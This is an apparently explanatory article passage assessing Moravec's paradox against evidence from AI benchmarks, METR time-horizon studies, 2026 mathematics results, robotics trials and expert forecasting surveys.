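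Ignoring two of the groups is enough to produce an inverse relation. Suppose that each group contains 100 tasks, and that each task has one score for humans and one for machines, with 1 meaning hard and 0 meaning easy. Over all 400 tasks, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is 0. If researchers consider *n* tasks from each interesting group and *k* from each dull one, the correlation is (*k* − *n*)/(*k* + *n*). With all 100 tasks from each interesting group but only 10 from each dull one, it is (10 − 100)/(10 + 100), or about −0.82.

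| Tasks kept from each dull group | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.82 |
| 0 | −1 |

A related argument is that people remember surprising cases more easily and so overestimate how common they are. Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind is called the availability heuristic. People tell stories about a computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up a pawn, but not about computers that add single digits correctly or fail to forecast wars, because those results are expected. Even if researchers worked on all four groups equally, people would still remember mostly the two surprising ones. On this view, human and machine difficulty are weakly related rather than opposite, so knowing that a child can do something is little help in guessing whether a machine can.

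Both arguments remove the evidence for a strong inverse relation, but neither shows that the true correlation is zero. Showing that would require a fair way to count tasks, and there is no obvious one. Judging the brightness of an image could count as one task or a thousand, and anyone who adds enough arithmetic problems to the list can make the correlation positive. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would be more principled, and would give a lot of weight to seeing and handling things, which are part of nearly every job.

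A task can also change groups as it gets larger. Narayanan puts thousands of "NP-complete" problems among those that will probably always be hard for AI. NP-completeness concerns how quickly the work grows, in the worst case, as a problem gets larger. A closely related problem is finding the shortest route through a set of points, which researchers solved exactly for a case with 85,900 points in 2006. At that size the problem is hard for people and manageable for a machine, but much larger cases may be hard for both.

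The sampling objection therefore weakens the inversion claim, which is about tasks in general. It doesn't affect the history claim, which is about the order in which researchers mechanized particular tasks. It also doesn't affect the computation claim, because the number of operations a vision program needs doesn't depend on which other tasks researchers find interesting.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

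METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which is more precise than sorting tasks into "easy" and "hard". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50 percent time horizon as the human completion time of tasks at which the AI is expected to succeed half the time. The AI usually works several times faster than the person.

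METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to an AI's successes and failures. On its software tasks, each doubling of a task's length typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An AI with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed at about 65 percent of 50-minute tasks, 50 percent of 100-minute tasks and about 35 percent of 200-minute tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to nine existing benchmarks and to records of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Most of the scores came from public leaderboards, and many of the human times were estimates. For one mathematics test, a researcher timed himself on 28 problems. The results are therefore rough, but the differences between domains are large.

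| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Clicking through menus is easier for most people than contest mathematics, but AI was much worse at it, which seems to support the paradox. In one computer-use test, more than three quarters of sampled failures involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the AI had planned the steps correctly. However, AI also did badly on a test that supplied the underlying structure of web pages, so errors in visual perception can't be the whole explanation. Computer use was improving about as fast as the intellectual tasks, so the fiftyfold gap amounts to a delay of a little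 under two years (about 5.6 doublings, at one every four months).

Within a single domain, tasks that were harder for people were usually harder for AI too, contrary to the inversion claim. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 software tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI rose with the time people needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

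Human and machine difficulty can be positively related within each kind of task but negatively related overall. In this invented example, difficulty runs from 1 to 7.

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 1 | 5 |
| Load a dishwasher | 2 | 6 |
| Iron a shirt | 3 | 7 |
| Fix a typing error in a program | 5 | 1 |
| Find a subtle bug | 6 | 2 |
| Redesign the program | 7 | 3 |

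The correlation between human and machine difficulty is +1 among the three household tasks and among the three programming tasks, but −0.71 across all six. Someone who knew only the overall figure would wrongly expect ironing to be easier for a robot than folding, because people find it harder. The kind of task matters most in this example, and human difficulty is a useful guide to machine difficulty only among tasks of the same kind.

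The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Sorting a large jar of buttons takes hours but isn't hard. METR tries to exclude this sort of work by choosing tasks that can't be split into independent pieces. Even so, tasks of similar length vary a lot in how hard they are for an AI agent. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

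Other measures of human difficulty are worse at predicting machine performance. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it, and that the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. People study chess, Go and poker for a lifetime, but machines surpassed the best players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. The inversion claim doesn't explain the 19-year gap between chess and Go.

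METR extended its software measurements in November 2026 with new evidence on tasks relevant to AI research, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures don't show how far driving or computer use has come since early 2025.

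### Questions that people find easy

If human and machine difficulty ran in opposite directions, machines should do badly on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no rising steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

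The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether each model was right consistently across variants and repeated attempts. The same five models averaged 86 percent on that measure. Some of the drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. But a person who can count mugs in one picture can normally count them in the next, so this inconsistency is still a real difference between models and people.

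Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. This part of the result best fits Moravec's view, because the remaining difficulty lies mostly in seeing what is there. But that difficulty is much smaller than the one he described in 1988, when machines could barely find the objects in a room.

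The best models answered nearly every question correctly, which is more impressive given how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model that could do much harder things. The availability heuristic makes people remember surprising failures like these, so the sample was biased towards examples of the paradox.

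Other tests select their questions more strictly. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), students in a graduate AI course each proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading models had failed. The researchers then removed questions that models solved easily or that were too hard for people. This left only one of Narayanan's four groups, the tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

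Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, report a much larger gap in vision. They collected 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and kept a question only if three people each answered it correctly on their own. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, answered 65.6 percent correctly in at least one of three tries. No model scored above 27.5 percent on counting, but GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 percent on noticing fine differences.

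People score 100 percent on these questions because of how the set was built, and the researchers also removed questions that models had mastered. Suppose a model correctly answers 9,700 of 10,000 easy questions about pictures. If researchers keep the 300 it got wrong and 300 it got right, its score falls from 97 percent to 50 percent, although the model has not changed. The overall figure from Su and colleagues is therefore a poor estimate of models' general visual ability. The differences between categories are more informative and suggest that counting is a particular weakness.

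Everyday reasoning in text used to be another weakness of AI models. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, on which nine people averaged 83.7 percent. Its developers once stated on its website that people did better than every model tested, the best of which had scored 81.9 percent, but they have since crossed that sentence out. Nine people is a small sample, so the exact date when models overtook them means little, but ordinary questions in text no longer show the gap between people and the best models that the inversion claim requires.

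### Mathematics in 2026

Most people rank research mathematics among the most difficult things. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the most famous of dozens of open problems that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved within a few months. djbinder considers this unprecedented in the history of science and writes that the closest comparison may be the experience of professional Go players after AlphaGo.

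The largest batch of results came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63 percent of those and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

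Leech and colleagues describe most of the model's 372 results as general proofs, and only 78 (21 percent) as counterexamples. This makes it less likely that the model succeeded as chess computers had, by searching through far more cases than a person could. Such a search works best for counterexamples, because a program can refute a statement about all whole numbers by finding one number that breaks it, but can never prove the statement by checking numbers one by one.

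Mathematicians also recognized familiar ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that the model used a technique of his in its solutions to two problems that he thought had almost nothing in common. The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

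The dates of these results are evidence against the inversion claim, even though it may seem to be supported by machines doing some of the hardest things people attempt. Computers learned to recognize everyday objects in photographs in the early 2010s, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. AI did not win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad until 2025, or start solving famous open problems in large numbers until 2026. In this list, the tasks that people find easier came first. Early on, reasoning was easy to automate only in the limited forms that Moravec had in mind, such as playing checkers and proving simple theorems of logic.

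The model produced no published result on some 3,600 of the 4,000 problems on OpenAI's list, and it fully solved only about 234, or 6 percent. Most of the list therefore remained hard for both people and that model. Narayanan expects everyone to forget these tasks, and the news in October was about the 372.

Whether a task is hard for machines also depends on the machine. As djbinder recalls, only a few years ago people were mocking language models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. Pocket calculators had been doing this for half a century. A test of the inversion claim in 2023 would have classed multiplication as hard for a chatbot but easy for a calculator.

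### Whether open-ended reasoning remains unsolved

In January 2026, Narayanan called expert reasoning in open-ended fields "still very much unsolved" for AI and warned that researchers generalize too readily from closed problems such as chess.

The mathematical results fit his distinction between closed and open-ended problems better than one might expect. Once a theorem is stated in a formal language, the permitted steps and the test of success are fixed, so proving it is a closed problem. Leech and colleagues report that about 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof that the program Lean could check.

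Still, he had described the domains in which symbolic reasoning works as "closed and extremely narrow", and mathematics is not narrow. The number of possible steps in a proof is unlimited, and finding the right ones can require ideas from several fields, as Sauer's example shows. If the Riemann hypothesis counts as a closed problem, closed problems include much of what people call scientific reasoning, and success on them is harder to dismiss than success at chess.

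METR's latest tests included tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes two of them, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who often writes with Narayanan, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

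These results support Narayanan, with some reservations. METR's staff know which evaluations they need and which they have already tried, and a capable outsider without that knowledge might also produce nothing they wanted. To separate poor judgment from missing background, METR would need designs from human outsiders given the same instructions as the models. The philosophy test includes a human comparison, so it is better evidence of a gap in judgment. However, grading arguments is only a small part of a philosopher's or a lawyer's work.

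Newsroom America also mentions evidence on the other side from the same month, a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. AI research is open-ended as a whole, even if many of its parts are not. Models can contribute a lot by writing code and running experiments while people decide what to try. That would not replace human expertise in Narayanan's sense, but it would change how much of a research job consists of judgment.

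His claim therefore needs to be narrower than it was in January. Models still fall short of experts at some tasks that depend on judgment, and nobody has shown that they can take over a whole legal practice or research program. But it is no longer accurate to call all of scientific research "unsolved", because AI now does important parts of it. To predict which parts AI can do, it is more useful to know whether a part has a reliable test of success than how difficult people find it.

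### Walking, driving and handling objects

The paradox usually treats physical skill as one thing. In practice, walking, driving and handling objects have advanced at very different speeds.

Robots progressed relatively quickly at walking and other whole-body movement. Boston Dynamics showed its humanoid robot Atlas doing a backflip in 2017, and in April 2025 the robot Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about 2 hours and 40 minutes, with several battery changes. This early progress fits the data explanation, because robots can practice walking in simulation. Running along a prepared course is much easier than crossing a cluttered living room, but either would have been far beyond the Stanford Cart.

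Driving involves even less contact, since a car normally touches only the road. The machine controls little more than steering, speed and braking. The hard part is seeing what is around the car and predicting what other people will do. Waymo has been testing cars on public roads for more than 15 years, and Narayanan considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers. He uses self-driving cars as an example to argue that new technology spreads slowly even after it works.

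METR's driving figures come from Tesla's system, which a person has to supervise. METR counted an hour of driving without the person taking over as success at an hour-long task. If people take over at random, once every 60 minutes on average, the car has an even chance of driving for 60 × ln 2, or about 42, minutes without a takeover. The driving horizon doubled roughly every 20 months, compared with about every 3 months for one set of contest mathematics problems. At those rates, the driving horizon would grow by a factor of 2.3 in two years and the mathematics horizon by a factor of 256. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but had no comparable data from it, so these figures show Tesla's progress rather than the best that machines could do.

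Handling objects has been the slowest of the three. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of household tasks, with bronze, silver and gold medals in five events. The gold-medal tasks include using a key, peeling an orange and cleaning a greasy pan. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes an attempt at them that December by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The company took a model it had already trained on a wide range of robot data and trained it further on each task, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them.

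Its robots completed the gold-medal task in three events and a silver-medal task in the other two. They went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed the pan. They could turn a sock inside out after about eight hours of data, but not a dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. They could peel the orange only by using a tool, which was against the rules. On average they succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task.

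Physical Intelligence also gave the same additional training to a standard model of images and text with no background in robotics. That model completed none of the tasks and got only 9 percent of the way on average. The comparison suggests that the robots' general experience mattered a great deal, which fits the company's view that the paradox is mainly about scarce data. With that experience, a robot needed only nine hours to learn to wash a greasy pan, which is fast for a machine.

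Because the company used somebody else's list of tasks, it could not pick only what its robots did well. But Holson had chosen the tasks because they were hard for robots, so an average over them understates what robots can do in general. The robots had also trained specifically for each task, so the average does not measure how well they would do in an unfamiliar home. In April 2025, an earlier model from the same company, π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. More recent projects have reported higher success rates on other tasks, such as the 89 percent that Pei describes for a hand with touch sensors. The 52 percent is best read as a result for difficult chores at the end of 2025, and robots have probably improved since.

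Even so, a robot that succeeds at half its chores would be of little use. If it attempts three such tasks in a row, each with a 52 percent chance of success, it completes all three only 14 percent of the time. Washing dishes requires much higher reliability. A robot that handles each plate safely 98 percent of the time has only a two-in-three chance of finishing 20 plates without an accident.

Mathematicians apply a far more lenient standard to AI. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it attempted, and mathematicians were stunned, because one correct proof is valuable however many attempts failed. A failed proof uses some computing time and can be discarded, while a failed attempt to carry a glass leaves broken glass on the floor. People therefore compare machines' best work in mathematics with their typical work in the kitchen, which explains part of the apparent difference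 in difficulty.

The contrast would be smaller if physical and intellectual tasks were held to the same standard. If a robot had to clean only one greasy pan in 20 attempts, it would already qualify, and a mathematician who had to solve every problem on OpenAI's list would fail, as the model did. The stricter standard for physical tasks is reasonable, because people have to deal with the failures. But it means robots may appear to make little progress for years while their success rate climbs from 50 to 95 percent, and then suddenly become useful when it passes 99 percent.

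Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the paradox for a similar reason. People who expect robotics to stay hard often conclude that they can put off dealing with its effects on jobs and safety. But computer vision was also a standard example of a hard problem until performance improved dramatically around 2012, and hardly anyone now cites recognizing everyday objects as evidence for the paradox.

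## How the paradox changed which milestones count as hard

For about forty years, many people expected a champion chess program to be able to do much more than play chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that such a machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a generally intelligent program would ever beat everyone at chess, and that it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

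IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, could only play chess. According to Moravec, the team that built it did not claim it was intelligent. They attributed its play to a large store of openings and endgames, a scoring system they had tuned with grandmasters, and enough speed to look ahead about seven moves by each player. In 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. McCarthy complained in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies.

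Hofstadter had a good reason to revise his view, though people sometimes call this moving the goalposts. Suppose someone in 1979 puts the odds that the builders of a chess machine have achieved general intelligence at 1 to 99, and thinks the machine is 20 times as likely to become champion if they have as if they haven't. News that it has become champion raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent. The person then learns that a program can win by fast search alone. If a narrow machine is just as likely to become champion as a general one, the factor of 20 falls to 1 and the probability returns to 1 percent.

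The paradox changed what a win at chess is taken as evidence for, but it doesn't mean that chess was easy to automate. By Moravec's account, reaching the top level of play took forty years, a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

Kasparov reported an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue's play and at times suspected that people were secretly supplying its strategy. Moravec sympathized, and predicted that the engineers who know a robot's mechanism best will be the last to admit that it has a mind. He recalled that people had called the first electronic computers "giant brains" because they did arithmetic like thousands of mathematicians. He thought the admiration faded partly because computers proved stupid at everything else, and partly because people do long calculations on paper, where every step looks mechanical. Kasparov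 had only seen Deep Blue play chess, so his impression is good evidence of how well it played but not of broader intelligence.

### Moravec's landscape of human competence

In 1998, Moravec compared growing computer power to water rising over a "landscape of human competence". Height represents how good people are at a skill, which he thought depended on how long their survival had required it. The peaks are skills everyone has, such as locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and arithmetic is in the lowlands. Skills on the lower ground take effort to learn, and only a few people work in each area.

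Moravec moved chess from the top of the usual scale of difficulty to near the bottom. Computers had already replaced human calculators and record clerks, and he had recent evidence that they had become competent at proving theorems. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks at Argonne National Laboratory and proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic, that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years.

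Moravec's map gives each skill a single height, which is a weakness because tasks within a skill vary widely in difficulty. In theorem proving, the Logic Theorist proved textbook theorems in 1956, EQP settled the Robbins conjecture forty years later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. Locomotion ranges from rolling across an empty floor to climbing over rocks. By the time of the Riemann proof, chatbots had been holding fluent conversations for several years and a two-legged robot had run a half-marathon faster than any person. Machines had therefore reached parts of two of Moravec's peaks before the top of one of his foothills, though hand-eye coordination fits his map much better.

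### A bird in a photograph

In September 2014 Randall Munroe published a comic in his web series *xkcd* about this change in what counts as hard. A woman asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a user took a photo in a national park. The programmer says this is easy and will take a few hours. She then asks for the app to check whether the photo shows a bird, and the programmer asks for a research team and five years. According to the caption, it can be hard in computer science to explain the difference between the easy and the virtually impossible.

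The joke depends on the reader knowing Moravec's lesson, since a small child can recognize a bird but cannot find a point on a map of park boundaries. But the label "virtually impossible" was already out of date, because the neural network that won the 2012 image competition could recognize dozens of kinds of bird. Less than a month after the comic appeared, the photo-sharing site Flickr released a web page called Park or Bird that could do both tasks.

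Munroe's estimate of five years was fair for a team that had to invent the method. By 2014 other people had done that work, and a programmer could train an existing kind of network on labeled pictures. The park lookup was likewise easy because others had already launched the positioning satellites and drawn the maps. In both cases, the programmer's estimate mostly reflected how much work remained.

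### What researchers predicted for individual tasks

Surveys of AI researchers can be used to check whether experts adopted the revised ranking and whether it was right. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers in mid-2016 about 32 milestones, with at least 24 answering about each. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, even if it chose not to. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, helped run this survey and later ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions in October 2023 and added tasks, including solving a famous open problem and wiring a house.

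In 2016 the researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best students in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. This is nearly the reverse of Moravec's order. They ranked jobs similarly, expecting machines to be able to replace retail salespeople in 10 to 20 years, surgeons in 31 to 46, and AI researchers in 80 to 124, depending on where each respondent had studied. The 2023 respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations as among the last jobs to be automated, followed by the sciences.

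Researchers may think their own work is special. They could also have reasoned that their jobs would be automated last, because someone has to automate all the others first. Moravec's paradox was famous by 2016, but most of these experts still did not expect AI to do mathematics before housework.

The table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of feasibility at 50 percent. The two forecasts from 2023 are marked.

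| Task and kind | Forecast | What has happened by December 2026 | Exact condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors (cognitive) | 2026 | Chatbots do this routinely | Yes, from about 2023 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition (cognitive) | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest; the best student scored 90 | Yes, in 2025 |
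| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, and also come up with the theorems (cognitive) | 2059 | Models prove many open conjectures, mostly ones that people chose | Only in part |
| Solve one long-standing open problem from a list, without further human input (cognitive) | 2050 (made in 2023) | An OpenAI model fully solved about 234 open problems from a list of some 4,000 | Yes, in 2026, on any ordinary reading |
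| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee (physical) | 2022 | Robots fold clothes, but apparently no published test shows them matching an employee | Not shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hardware (physical) | 2024 | Robots build small structures from bricks | Not shown |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot (physical) | 2028 | A robot ran a half-marathon faster than the human record | Very likely feasible, though the record was over another distance |
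| Install the electrical wiring in a new house (physical) | 2040 (made in 2023) | No robot is known to do the whole job | No, but not yet due |

Two entries in the last column depend heavily on the wording. The 2023 survey named the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, as examples of long-standing open problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not strictly meet the condition, because Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on it with the models. OpenAI's results are a better match, since the company gave its model a list. For publishable theorems, the respondents had to imagine a machine that also decides what is worth proving, which is a different skill from finding proofs.

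The running result comes from Beijing's half-marathon. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, reports that only six of the 21 robots finished in 2025. Yan (2026), in *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, reports that the winning robot on April 19, 2026, navigated on its own and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Over 21.1 km, it averaged about 2 minutes and 23 seconds per kilometer. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, and no person has run that distance in less than 12 and a half. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that another robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds that August, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58.

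### Where the forecasts went wrong

The largest errors were for cognitive tasks, specifically mathematics. AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 24 years earlier than forecast, and the open-problem forecast, made only in 2023, was also about 24 years too late. Among the physical tasks, the running forecast was about two years too late, while the laundry forecast is so far about five years too early and the LEGO forecast about two.

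Comparing the errors in years is a little unfair, because a forecast for 2022 cannot yet have missed by more than about five years. Robots would have to fail at laundry until 2046 for that error to match the Putnam's. It therefore helps to compare proportions. The Putnam took 9.4 years instead of the predicted 33.8, so the forecast was 3.6 times the actual wait. The open problem took 3 years instead of 27, a factor of nine. Laundry has taken 10.5 years so far against a forecast of 5.6, a factor of 1.9 that is still rising. Mathematics still has the larger errors on this measure, but the laundry forecast looks worse than it did in years.

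*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) lists median answers from the respondents who were asked when a task would reach a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance. The 90 percent date for folding laundry was 2026. The 10 percent date for the Putnam was 2031, but AI succeeded at it in 2025. The typical respondent was therefore confident that AI would fold laundry by 2026 and even more confident that it would not succeed at the Putnam by 2025, and seems to have been wrong about both.

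AI did not master all cognitive tasks early. The researchers expected it to beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, by 2019. Rethink Priorities found no public success by February 2023. This is weak evidence that the task was infeasible, because well-funded laboratories have little reason to work on Angry Birds. Several well-funded companies want robots to fold laundry, so the lack of a convincing result there is stronger evidence that the task is hard.

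The near-term forecasts were better. Rethink Priorities judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, while the researchers' answers had implied about nine. It also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Making all their predicted waiting times 50 percent longer would have raised the score to 0.26, and randomly swapping the dates between tasks gave 0.31 in a single trial. So the researchers knew something about the order in which tasks would arrive, at least over the first few years. But text and coding were ahead of their forecasts, while robotics and game playing were behind.

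These dates are less precise than they look, because the answers depended on how the question was worded. People asked when AI would have a 50 percent chance of composing a top-forty song typically said in 10 years, but people asked for the chance within 10 years typically said 27.5 percent. The wording also affects the forecast for the running race. The table combines both wordings and gives 2028, whereas Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists 2026, the year the robot beat the half-marathon record. That two-year difference matters when judging the race forecast, though it wouldn't change the verdict on the Putnam forecast.

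### How later forecasts moved

By 2023 the researchers expected AI to reach the mathematical milestones much sooner. They gave it an even chance of meeting the Putnam milestone within ten years, and moved their forecast for publishable theorems from 2059 to 2045. They still expected a robot to be able to wire a house five years before AI could routinely produce those theorems.

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 of the dates had moved later. Much of this was unavoidable, because respondents in 2023 could not give a date that had already passed, such as 2022 for laundry, and the survey included every old task whether or not AI had already achieved it. The 15 later dates are therefore poor evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic.

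Experts remained cautious about AI's progress in mathematics until shortly before the breakthroughs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed about a year later.

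Forecasters made a similar mistake about programming. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard coding problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though later scores could be lower because the problem set changes over time. Forecasts for a single year tend to be more accurate. Those examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly close on benchmarks.

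### Erdil's ranking of jobs

In December 2024 Erdil used the paradox to rank kinds of work by how soon AI would automate them, in part or in full. He expected four kinds to go relatively early:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research, where he saw a shortage of good training data as the only obstacle
- software engineering, which is new in evolutionary terms and has plenty of data
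- novels, music and digital art, provided the audience doesn't need the artist to be human
- large parts of senior management, although he expected people to keep the posts for social and legal reasons

Erdil expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate because it requires dexterity. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in this group, even though they usually work face to face, because he thought their jobs made few complex demands on the senses and hands.

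Erdil's list differs from Pinker's 1994 list mainly in its treatment of language. Pinker counted answering a question as hard for machines, whereas Erdil, writing after ChatGPT, put language among the easier skills to automate. Erdil kept the general rule but reclassified language, which is easier to do once the outcome is known.

After two years, his ranking looks accurate for both the earliest and the latest milestones. Mathematics is the clearest success, because he put it in the early group when the latest published survey forecast publishable theorems for 2045. AI can also finish software tasks that take a person about a week, but software was a safer choice because programmers were already using AI heavily when he wrote. The record is mixed for AI research. METR found that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, but METR's staff saw no use for any of the evaluations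 that models designed for them.

For office work more generally, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses workers' judgments of AI output on text-based job tasks. If recent trends continue, its model projects success rates on most of these tasks of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 at a minimally sufficient standard, and 78 to 91 percent at a superior one. These projections are compatible with Erdil's order but test only half of it, because the study did not measure manual work. Art and management are harder to score. AI produces a great deal of music and text, but the standard "partly automated" is so loose that almost any use of AI would meet it.

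At the other end, no robot does a plumber's or a mechanic's whole job, and the surgical robots that hospitals commonly use are tools that a surgeon steers. At the end of 2025, robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts at difficult household chores. Erdil expected any job that demands a lot of perception and sensorimotor skill to be difficult to automate. Driving is the main exception. A taxi driver has to watch a busy street for hours, yet Waymo had been giving the public driverless rides for four years when he published the ranking. His rule works much better for manual work than for jobs that depend mainly on vision.

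### False alarm and false comfort

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan warns of false alarm about reasoning and false comfort about robotics. People who believe reasoning is easy for machines expect AI to be superhuman soon at running a company or a government. He thinks this belief encourages both extreme policies, such as funding AI science at the expense of human scientists, and the fear that politicians and generals will have to hand their decisions to AI.

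Events since 2016 support the warning about comfort more strongly than the warning about alarm. Most AI researchers did not think mathematical reasoning was close, and they were wrong by decades. Taking the paradox literally would have produced a better forecast for the Putnam. Narayanan's concern still applies to the next step in the argument, from proving theorems to governing. A minister has no proof checker and may wait years to learn whether a policy worked. Success at the Putnam is weak evidence about political judgment, for much the same reason that Deep Blue's win was weak evidence about anything but chess.

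At the Beijing half-marathon in April 2025, most of the robots failed to finish and the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. The winning time fell by more than two thirds in one year, although the 2025 results had made it natural to expect that human runners would stay ahead for a long time. Robots' skill with their hands may not improve as suddenly, because simulation works much better for training them to run than to handle objects. An observer in 2025 could not have inferred this difference from how easy people find the two tasks.

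Narayanan advises relying less on predicting breakthroughs and more on adapting to technology that already works, since new inventions spread slowly. His example is electric power, which took 40 years to replace steam in factories. The advice suits robots, because people have to build, deliver and repair them. It is less reassuring about advances in reasoning, because a company that already uses a language model can switch to a better one without rebuilding anything.

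## Why many current definitions separate cognitive from physical work

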